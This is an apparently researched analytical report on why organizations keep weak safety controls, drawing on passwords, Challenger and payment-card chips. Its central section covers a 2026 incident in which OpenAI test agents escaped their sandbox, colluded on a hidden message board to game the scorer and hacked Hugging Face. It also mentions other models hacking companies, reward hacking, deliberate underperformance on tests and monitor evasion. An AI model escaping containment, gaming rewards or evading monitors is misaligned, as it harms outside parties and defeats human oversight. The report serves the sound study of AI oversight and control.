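Password rules offer a comparison that doesn't depend on AI developers' own explanations. Looser rules with a limit on guessing were easier for everybody, and large companies had shown that they worked, yet American sites mostly moved toward stricter rules. Running cost can't explain why an organization keeps the more annoying of two options. It also only partly explains why a developer leaves safeguards off its internal models after building them for the public, though monitoring internal work does take some computing and staff time.

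A developer can also reduce a safeguard's cost. Anthropic's classifiers became cheap because its researchers worked on that problem, and OpenAI already used a similar arrangement for biology, running a fast filter before a slower check. A company that has called a safeguard too expensive for years without trying to make it cheaper is probably making an excuse.

Anthropic has published its method, so competitors that run their own models could try it. Companies that let anyone download their models have a better reason not to, because users who run a model on their own computers can leave the classifier out.

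## How warnings are handled inside a developer

The rule for switching treats a company as one person with one opinion about each control. In practice, an engineer may notice a weakness, a manager may have the authority to stop the work, and a research team may get the credit for finishing it on time.

Suppose an alert comes in during an overnight test. Stopping the test would waste $100,000 of work, and letting it run has a one-in-500 chance of causing an incident that costs the company $200 million. The expected loss from letting it run is $400,000, so the company should stop the test. But 499 times out of 500 nothing would have gone wrong, so someone who lets the test run will usually have nothing to explain, while whoever stops it will have to explain the wasted money to annoyed colleagues.

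Warnings also get lost on the way up. If three people in turn have to understand a warning and pass it on, and each does so 70% of the time, it gets through only about a third of the time.

The people who worry most about safety may have little authority. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an anonymous former senior employee recalls a time when Aleksander Mądry, who led work on catastrophic risks, was the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". This is one person's recollection of a period before Mądry's reassignment.

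### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how organizations get used to warnings. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Hot gas had damaged seals on several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers examined the damage, found an explanation and judged the risk acceptable. The night before the accident, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them.

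Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people repeatedly depart from an expected standard without a disaster, until they no longer regard what they are doing as a departure. The managers had mostly followed their organization's procedures for accepting known risks, and Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. On her account, the danger, *d* in the rule for switching, no longer looked large to them by then.

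When a fault causes no harm, it is reasonable to worry about it somewhat less, but the outcome is often only weak evidence that the fault is harmless. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that a recurring fault is dangerous, and that a dangerous fault would cause a disaster one time in 20. If the fault recurs ten times without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 50% to 37%. An AI developer should be even slower to relax, because the next warning may involve a more capable model.

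### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents based on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

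Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could make illegitimate answers look legitimate.

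OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what its staff had seen by then:

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no action |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents that were scanning the internal network and using a message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
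| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | They took it offline, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced an intrusion the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert about OpenAI's own systems led to evidence linking its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

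The main intrusion took place from July 11 to 13. OpenAI learned of its role a week later, from an investigation that began with an attack on its own systems.

The June 27 decision looks most like normalization of deviance. Responders recognized that the agents were doing something unexpected, but the test continued. OpenAI has not published the reasons for the advice. Signs of hacking may not have seemed alarming because the agents were being tested on hacking.

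The decisions of early July were a different kind of failure. Responders treated the compromised service as a serious incident, shut it down and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But the leaders did not know about the message board, although the June 27 responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. They fixed the flaw they knew about, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

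According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug*, OpenAI had paused internal use of a mathematical research model and rebuilt its safeguards. The company argued that a safety check should consider what a whole sequence of actions is working toward, as well as whether each action is allowed. Warnings also need to be considered as a sequence. The sighting in May, the alert in June and the outage in July were much more worrying together than separately, but it seems nobody with the authority to stop the tests had connected them.

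### What OpenAI knew and what it learned later

After a disaster, old warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Large companies get many alerts, and an investigator who already knows the outcome can easily pick out the few that mattered.

Some problems were recognizable at the time. The internet access that staff saw in May was already against the rules for those tests. By June 27, responders knew that agents meant to work separately were communicating, and by July 5, OpenAI knew that agents could take over one of its internal services.

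Other facts emerged only from the investigation:

- Earlier training had rewarded some of this behavior. In one case an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate and received full credit.
- None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.
- Agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more time to reason.

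OpenAI already had the results behind the figures on unsolved tasks, and ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible. But before July, nobody had much reason to think that impossible tasks would lead to an attack on another company.

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26 that differ slightly on how much the company should have understood. The technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses "should" instead of "could".

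Outsiders can't settle the question, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13. That week includes the attack but none of the earlier decisions, so the history of the warnings depends on OpenAI's account. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) mentions reports that the company "may have limited an independent audit". METR thanked OpenAI for about 1,300 transcripts and for access to staff, and called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

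### Tests without the public safeguards

OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards that protect its public products. It had a good reason to turn off the classifiers that block hacking requests, because they would have hidden how capable the models were. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm, since the model can still do its best on the test.

OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought of agents in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it had tested the isolated environment and believed it would contain the agents. Because OpenAI was relying on that one control, little else could stop the agents when it failed.

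OpenAI later estimated that one of its other safeguards, the instructions and software around the model in ChatGPT, could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym. It also found that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This second estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior. If the system in use by late August included those improvements, the version available in July might have given less warning. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the test continued after staff had an alert on June 27, two weeks before the intrusion.

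Other developers had similar gaps. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing. Gioino reports that the models were running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reports that a Meta model got into an outside system because an independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly. The people who could have noticed that mistake worked for more than one company.

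Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. They may have looked harder once a competitor had found a problem. Carelessness at OpenAI can't fully explain failures that occurred at several companies. The developers had all protected products that customers and journalists could see more than tests that only employees saw.

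In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevent the misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true of work the guardrails cover, but some of Anthropic's main safeguards were off in the tests it had disclosed in July.

### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. On July 25 it stopped all work with the research model that had led the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

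OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new monitoring rules. Monitors must cover all use of Astra as an agent, all reinforcement learning, and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

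In June, the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. A person who pauses a harmless test is now following instructions, so they have less to explain to annoyed colleagues. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run, who can approve restarting it and which teams have to respond.

A rule like this can become less effective if nearly every alert is false, because staff may start clearing alerts by habit, as users of Claude Code did with permission requests. OpenAI is working on systems that would stop an evaluation automatically when nobody responds.

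OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, or about $20 million for every $100 million. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, but gives no dollar figure.

Both the incident and Astra's abilities contributed to these changes. On August 7, OpenAI had determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking, and its Preparedness Framework committed it to pausing development at that level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Eight days later, it described them as a response to both the incident and Astra's abilities. The two causes are hard to separate, partly because a model from the same family as Astra took part in the attack on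 OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three then published a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight bodies, and OpenAI responded the next day. The researchers and the company disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

OpenAI fired three AI safety researchers over what it called a "breach of trust", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the information or how the researchers had allegedly mishandled it.

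ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored. According to a letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

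The public evidence doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly right. A company that holds dangerous technical information needs rules about who may share it, and an employee could break one of those rules while doing useful safety work.

The effect of the dismissals on other employees depends on what those employees believe. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Suppose an employee thinks that raising a concern carries a 2% chance of dismissal, and that the job is worth $2 million over the next few years. Speaking up would then cost the employee an expected $40,000, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. If OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, it could reduce this fear by explaining more clearly what staff may tell outside evaluators. It will need clear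 rules on this anyway, now that embedded evaluators have begun work inside the company.

### Protection for staff who report risks

Two years earlier, in 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. In their letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, they asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

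California's SB 53 makes some of this protection law. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or certain colleagues about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed of the company's response.

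These protections have limits that matter in a case like the Hugging Face incident. To qualify under the first heading, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic. The law defines catastrophic as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An engineer who saw an agent leaving notes for other agents in May would have struggled to argue that the danger met this standard. The law's list of protected recipients also omits journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. The law therefore gives less protection to employees who report small early signs, when someone could still act on them easily, than to those who report an obvious danger.

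Legal protection also doesn't help when people hear a warning but misunderstand it. OpenAI has given no indication that anyone punished the team that saw the disallowed internet access in May. An anonymous hotline would probably have helped less than a rule about whom to tell and what that person had to do next.

### Which terms of the rule the incident moved

The incident mainly changed *d*, the amount by which OpenAI believed better controls would reduce the risk. Suppose a developer spends $500 million a year on computing that needs monitoring, and monitoring adds 20%, or $100 million. If the developer would bear $2 billion of the damage from a serious escape, monitoring is worth the money only if it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than five percentage points. Staff who trusted the isolated environment might have estimated a reduction of one point in June, but after July an estimate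 of ten points would have been easy to defend.

The developer's share of the harm, *a*, probably rose as well. Hugging Face suffered the intrusion, but OpenAI faced bad publicity and investigations by state attorneys general. The incident may also have raised estimates of *L*, because it showed that a routine test of an unreleased model could harm another company.

Monitoring was still expensive, so lower running costs can't explain the change. Switching to a new safeguard may have been easier for a while, because installing one causes less extra delay when training has already stopped. The incident also gave OpenAI a way to get some recognition for its internal controls. Few outsiders had paid attention to them before July, but afterward the company could publish its monitoring rules to show that it was being careful.

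Some evidence suggests that the change has lasted. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In June, staff had let a test continue after an alert about agents scanning the internal network. OpenAI's containment was still weak in September, since the model should not have been able to reach the internet at all, but the company responded much more cautiously than it had in June.

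OpenAI resumed the training on October 23 after barring internet access for it, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It had also used its strongest models to attack the new environments, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This was a second long interruption while competitors were still training, so OpenAI was willing to accept more than one delay.

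Both pauses came while politicians and journalists were watching closely. By early December the new monitoring rules were less than four months old, and the offline environments had been in use for about six weeks. Shuttle engineers first found a damaged seal in 1981, more than four years before the Challenger accident.

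## When keeping a weak control is the right choice

An organization can live with a known weakness without drifting toward a disaster like Challenger's. Sometimes every alternative is worse in a way that critics overlook because they compare only security. Passwords are the best-studied example. Experts have wanted to replace them for decades, but nearly every website still accepts them.

### What passwords do well

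*The quest to replace passwords* (Bonneau, Herley and colleagues, 2012) compared passwords with 35 proposed replacements, including fingerprints, hardware tokens and codes printed on paper. It listed 25 benefits that an ideal login method would have. These covered security (such as resistance to phishing), usability (such as having nothing to carry) and deployability (such as working in any browser and costing almost nothing per user).

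For each method, one researcher decided whether it offered each benefit fully, almost or not at all, and the others checked the ratings. Passwords did badly on security, but no method could do better on deployability:

| Type of benefit | Number of benefits | Passwords offer fully | Almost | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Deployability | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Security | 11 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

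Most of the replacements were more secure than passwords, but all of them were worse in some other way. For example, passwords let users log in quickly, are easy to reset and don't require users to carry anything. None of the paper or hardware tokens offered even two of those three benefits. A card reader that some banks used for online banking got full marks for security, although other researchers had already found major flaws in it.

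Bonneau and colleagues refused to add up the ratings, because the importance of each benefit depends on the website. They suggested that readers who wanted a total choose their own weight for each benefit. Suppose a bank gives resistance to phishing a weight of 10, having nothing to carry 2 and negligible cost 1. A token that offers only the first benefit scores 10, and a password that offers only the other two scores 3. A free discussion forum might use weights of 1, 3 and 3 instead, which would give the token 1 and the password 6.

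The comparison favored passwords in one respect, because the researchers defined four of the six deployability benefits by what passwords already do. They acknowledged this but argued that replacements do have to fit into a web built around passwords. They had also helped design four of the replacements, so any bias toward their own work would have counted against passwords.

A more serious problem is that a replacement can be well worth adopting even if it doesn't match passwords on every benefit. The results show that switching means losing some benefits, but not that the loss outweighs the gains.

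### Passwords as the best fit

Herley and van Oorschot (2012) argued in *A Research Agenda Acknowledging the Persistence of Passwords* that passwords are the best fit for many purposes, but are not enough on their own where the highest security is needed. A new website can give a million people passwords for almost nothing, and anyone who forgets one can reset it by email within minutes.

They also pointed out that nobody knew how much harm passwords caused. Recent estimates of losses from all cybercrime ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. When attackers leaked 32 million passwords from the company RockYou, no visible surge in fraud followed. One possible reason is that thieves steal more passwords than they can use, because they need accomplices to move money out of the accounts. If so, halving the number of stolen passwords might barely reduce fraud.

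Most companies had chosen to keep passwords, and they presumably know their own losses. Herley and van Oorschot thought that anyone who called this a mistake was claiming to know the companies' business better than they did. But a company's choice shows at most what is best for the company. People reuse passwords, so a leak at one site can expose their accounts at others, and the first site has little reason to count those losses. Many small sites, such as the online shops that inherited Shopify's five-character password minimum, never made a choice.

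Herley and van Oorschot also recommended abolishing forced password changes, because they thought the burden greatly outweighed the benefit in nearly all circumstances.

### How large websites compensate

Large websites can tolerate weak passwords partly because they don't rely on them alone. In a follow-up article, Bonneau, Herley and colleagues (2015) explained that many treat a correct password as one piece of evidence about who is logging in, along with the user's location, device, time of login and even typing style. If something looks wrong, the site can ask for a code sent by phone. Some British banks let customers view their accounts with only a password but required a security token to move money.

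Guessing passwords through a website's login page also attracts attention. Suppose a site has a million users who each log in once a day, and an attacker makes 1,000 guesses at every account. That is a billion attempts, as many as the site's real users make in nearly three years. If real users mistype their password 5% of the time, they would take more than 50 years to produce as many failures.

Google combined 120 signals of this kind and reported that spammers compromised 99.7% fewer accounts in 2013. Google's figure covers spammers, who are easier to spot because they need many accounts. An attacker who studies a single victim leaves much less evidence.

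This kind of protection requires data and engineers that a small shop doesn't have. It also gives large companies a reason to collect more personal information and can lock out people who travel or share an account with their spouse. Accepting weak passwords may therefore be reasonable for Google but not for a small website that copies Google's login page without the systems behind it.

### What passkeys have changed

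A *passkey* replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website stores one key, which is useless to a thief, and the user's device holds the other. The user unlocks the device's key with a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan. The device uses that key only on the genuine website, and the user has no secret to type into a fake one.

Frank Stajano, one of the four researchers behind the 2012 comparison, had designed a similar system in 2011, and the comparison grew out of that work. Gardner (2026) writes that passkeys are finally gaining acceptance, but that replacements for passwords still face obstacles the researchers identified, such as deployment costs and compatibility with older systems.

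*The State of Passkeys 2026*, published by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, reports that people have 5 billion of them in active use. Of 11,000 consumers surveyed in ten countries, 75% had enabled one on at least some accounts. But passwords are still far from disappearing. At 57% of the 1,400 organizations surveyed, employees still mainly signed in with methods vulnerable to phishing.

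People often don't use passkeys even when they could. In 2025 the FIDO Alliance reported that 93% of accounts at a group of large services could use passkeys, but only 36% had one. According to the password manager Dashlane, its users used passkeys for 28% of their logins at Google and 8% at eBay (Muncaster (2026), *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*). In a survey by two companies that sell login products, 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, but 43% still logged in to work with a password (Pogorelec (2026), *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*).

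Organizations that hadn't eliminated passwords gave a variety of reasons, none of them dominant. The most common, at 16% each, were that their current login method was good enough for now, that older systems might not work with the new one, and that employees might have trouble recovering lost accounts. Another 13% cited compliance, policy or audits. These reasons correspond roughly to *d*, *S*, *U* and *V* in the rule for switching.

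Passkeys probably still don't match passwords on every benefit. For example, they are awkward on shared computers, and someone who loses a phone may need another way in. Large organizations are adopting them anyway. The British government began offering them in September to the more than 23 million users of its login service (Jadhav (2026), in *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*), and Microsoft is making them the default for business accounts (Hale (2026), in *Goodbye SMS or phone calls*).

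In 2012 a website could reasonably say it kept passwords because nothing better was practical. A large website has a much weaker case for that now. Adding passkeys achieves less than it seems to if the old password still works, because an attacker can ask the victim for the password. Few companies have been willing to stop accepting passwords, though the owner of Yahoo Japan has announced that passkeys will become mandatory in spring 2027.

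### Several imperfect layers

An AI developer can make an argument much like Google's. The developer's refusal training, classifiers and monitors may each be weak, but an attacker has to get past all of them. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

The result changes completely if the layers share a weakness. Suppose that 1% of attacks use a disguise that fools every layer. To keep each layer's overall miss rate at 10%, assume that each one independently misses about 9.1% of the remaining attacks. The three layers together then miss 1% + 99% × 0.091³, or about 1.07%. The same calculation gives the other rows:

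| Attacks that fool every layer | Each layer misses | Three layers together miss | Successful attacks per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | 1.07% | 107 |
| 5% | 10% | 5.01% | 501 |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 1,000 |

A developer that tested each layer separately would find that each one missed 10% of attacks, but it would have to test the layers together to learn whether they failed independently. In 1,000 varied attacks, it could expect about one to succeed if the failures were independent, and about 11 if 1% of attacks fooled every layer.

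Adding more layers with the same weakness wouldn't help much either. In the second row, a fourth such layer would reduce successful attacks only from 107 to 101. A developer that trains its model and its classifiers on similar examples of misuse may have this problem, because a request disguised in an unfamiliar way could fool them all. Customer identity checks are more likely to fail for different reasons, so they may add more protection even if they are weaker by themselves.

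Attackers also learn from failed attempts. If they can tell which layer stopped them and can keep the part of their attack that worked, they need about ten attempts for each layer, or 30 in all. If they have to get past all three at once by luck, they need about 1,000. A developer can make learning harder by not revealing why it refused a request and by suspending accounts after repeated attempts.

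Adding a layer of protection can weaken the others. Bonneau and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose much weaker passwords when they knew a second check protected the account. Similarly, before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI trusted its isolated test environment and left its monitors off.

A developer that layers its safeguards has good reason to keep a weak one if it stops attacks the others miss. Multiplying the safeguards' miss rates together is not enough to show that it does.

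### Easy tests that a model fails

An easy test for a dangerous capability can be useful even if passing it proves almost nothing, because it is still reassuring when a model fails. The test is also cheap to run, so the developer can save its expensive tests for models that pass.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the easy test 98% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 1%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 29%, and the developer needs better evidence.

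| Version of the test | Chance of danger if the model fails | Chance of danger if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 1% | 29% |
| Poor testing: a dangerous model passes only 70% of the time | 16% | 23% |
| Saturated: harmless models also pass 98% of the time | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, the developer hasn't got the model to do its best, or the model has deliberately done badly, so its failure on the test isn't very reassuring. Some of Meta's hacking tests showed that this is a realistic worry. The test must also measure an ability the danger depends on. A model might fail a quiz about laboratory theory and still be good at spotting mistakes in a photograph of an experiment.

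In the last row, nearly every model passes, so the developer learns nothing from the result. This is already true of several biology tests for leading models. But a test that is useless for a developer's largest model may still rule out danger in a small, cheap one, so it can make sense to keep the test for some models and drop it for others.

### When no better method exists

For some risks, better tests may not exist yet. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, thinks this is true of the risk that humanity loses control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. They can't confidently limit the risk even for the next few months, because self-improving AI might suddenly become far more capable.

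Cotra therefore worries that the current enthusiasm for auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Auditors need claims precise enough to check, but companies rarely make such claims about this risk, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra values outside verification but thinks evidence is needed more urgently. Investigators should form hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for many ways to test them before anyone settles on standards.

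This is a reasonable defense of weak tests, because a field has to start with the methods it has, but it doesn't justify secrecy. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, for three reasons. Competitors could copy methods that work, which they can't easily do now because public reports leave out the practical details. Scientists with no financial interest in faster development could join the debate. And readers could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job or just been friendly to the company. METR's own report fell short of this, since it described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

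Cotra applies the argument only to loss of control. A developer can't use it for biological weapons, where human uplift trials are difficult but feasible. Even for loss of control, auditors can check simpler claims without waiting for the science, such as whether a company's monitors cover all the work it says they cover. The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord could start with those claims.

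Using the best available test doesn't make a model safe to release. If the test can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, the developer still doesn't know which it has. The developer may have good reason to keep using the test while restricting the model or slowing down, and Cotra thinks companies should slow down on their own when they need to. A test can also remain the best available for years because nobody pays to develop a better one.

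### Justified or just convenient

These arguments are easy to misuse, since a developer that simply wants to avoid trouble can make all of them. Four questions help to separate the two situations:

1. Has the developer disclosed what the control can't do? A general statement that no safeguard is perfect doesn't count. Outsiders need to know which attacks get through or which conclusions a test can't support.
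2. Do its decisions allow for the weakness? One way to check is to imagine that the control had failed completely. If the developer's decision would then be indefensible, it is relying on the control too much.
3. Is anyone paying for a replacement? Staff, money and a deadline are better evidence than a statement that more research is needed.
4. Has the developer said when it will retire the control? Yahoo Japan's owner has set a date for passwords. For an AI test, the condition could be a score above which the developer will no longer treat the result as reassuring.

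Good answers to the four questions don't prove that keeping a control is right. A developer could be honest about a weak control and plan to replace it, but still expose the public to a risk that isn't worth taking. However, a developer that does badly on all four questions has little basis for claiming that it is keeping the control for good reasons.

OpenAI's monitoring of its models' chain of thought is a useful test case because the company relies on it heavily and has admitted that the monitoring is imperfect. OpenAI does well on the first question because it disclosed the monitors' weaknesses when it released GPT-6 Astra.

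OpenAI's record on the second has improved. Staff now have to pause the most serious suspicious activity by default, and the ban on internet access during training would still give some protection if the monitors missed something. Astra's use outside training is more concerning because many agents need the internet for their work. It is hard to judge from outside whether the remaining safeguards would be enough without the monitors, but the evaluators now working inside the company may be able to find out.

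The third answer is only partly reassuring. Methods that go beyond the chain of thought are under development, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a budget or a date for them.

OpenAI also doesn't appear to have said what would make it stop relying on the monitors. It could, for example, announce that if a model evades them in more than 5% of tests, it will no longer treat monitoring as a reason to let that model work unsupervised. The right figure is debatable, but it would be best to choose one before the next model is ready, because if each model is only slightly harder to monitor than the last, there may never be an obvious point at which to stop relying on monitoring.

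For now, the monitoring looks justified. It catches some misbehavior, adds about 20% to what OpenAI pays for the computing it covers, and has no proven substitute. That judgment should change if a better method becomes practical and OpenAI leaves it unused, as many websites have done with passkeys.

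## What replaced weak controls in other industries

For years after better alternatives were available, most American banks still relied on the magnetic stripe, most website owners on unencrypted pages, and most European car regulators on the laboratory emissions test. OpenAI, by contrast, can say that its monitors have no proven substitute.

### The magnetic stripe

The magnetic stripe on a payment card carries a verification code that never changes. A thief who copies the stripe can use a computer and a small device to write it onto another card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a code stolen from one payment can't be used for another. France began using chip cards in 1992 and the United Kingdom switched between 2003 and 2006, according to Sullivan's *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*.

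American banks and shops kept using the magnetic stripe for another decade, and much of the fraud moved to them. The Congressional Research Service's *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (2016) reports that the United States had about a quarter of the world's card payments but about half of the world's card fraud losses.

It also put the price of switching at $6 billion or more. Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction*, cite estimates of about $2 for a chip card, compared with pennies for a striped one, and $500 to $1,000 for a terminal. Sullivan thought chips might cut American fraud losses by as much as 40%, or about $1.4 billion of the $3.4 billion lost in 2009. At that rate the change would take more than four years to pay for itself. When a thief used a counterfeit card in a shop, the issuing bank usually covered the loss, so a shop that bought a chip terminal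 mostly saved the bank money.

Cooper and Zywicki argue that switching late was efficient. Security at the till and security in the network can partly replace each other, and how much of each a country needs depends on its telecommunications. Nearly all American terminals had a live connection to the card issuer, so the issuer could check each payment as it happened. But their model assumes, as a first approximation, that a card network chooses what is best for everyone in the system, which is much of what critics of the delay would dispute.

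In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced a new rule for who would pay for counterfeit cards from October 1, 2015:

| | Bank has issued a chip card | Bank has issued only a striped card |
|---|---|---|
| Shop has a chip terminal | Bank pays, as before | Bank pays, as before |
| Shop has no chip terminal | Shop pays | Bank pays, as before |

Only one of the four outcomes changed, but it gave both banks and shops a reason to adopt chips. A bank that issued chip cards could pass losses to shops without chip terminals. Once customers had those cards, a shop could avoid the losses by buying a terminal.

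Suppose a shop takes $500,000 a year in card payments at the till, and $9 in every $10,000 is lost to counterfeit cards. Under the new rule the shop would bear up to $450 of losses a year, so a $750 terminal would pay for itself in under two years. A shop with a tenth of the sales would need almost 17 years. It might still buy one, because counterfeiters have reason to concentrate on shops that haven't upgraded.

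### Counterfeit cards after 2015

Visa (2019) reports that 392,000 American shops and other locations accepted chip cards in September 2015, and 3.7 million did in June 2019. Less than 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit payments used chips in 2015, compared with nearly 90% in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

Visa also reports that between 2015 and early 2019, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87% at merchants that had completed the upgrade and by 62% across all merchants. The Kansas City Fed's figures for debit cards are much less impressive. They give the counterfeit losses on every $10,000 of in-person spending, and the 2023 figures come from Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*:

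| Debit network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover (traditionally signature) | $9.00 | $6.60 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| Star, NYCE, Pulse and similar (traditionally PIN) | $3.20 | $4.40 | $1.70 | $2.20 |

Both sets of results may be right. Visa's figures include credit cards and stop in 2019, while the Kansas City Fed's cover only debit cards, mostly from large banks, and rely on an estimate of how much of the spending was in person. Counterfeiters may also have found a way around the chip. They install hidden readers on fuel pumps and cash machines, copy the stripe, and make a card with a deliberately damaged chip. When the terminal can't read the chip, it may read the stripe instead. In Australia and France, counterfeit losses were about 10 cents per $10,000 in 2021.

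American banks also left out part of the stronger control. Most countries introduced chips together with PINs, but American credit cards required only a signature, and the card networks dropped that requirement in 2018. Losses from lost or stolen Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit cards almost tripled between 2015 and 2021.

Some fraud moved online, where a chip doesn't help. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) found in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose by more, from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

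That may partly reflect growth in online shopping, not just criminals changing targets. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, calculated fraud as a share of online and other remote debit spending and found no surge just after 2015, although many countries that had switched earlier did see one. Criminals in the United States may have had little need to move to remote fraud because in-person fraud was still easy enough there.

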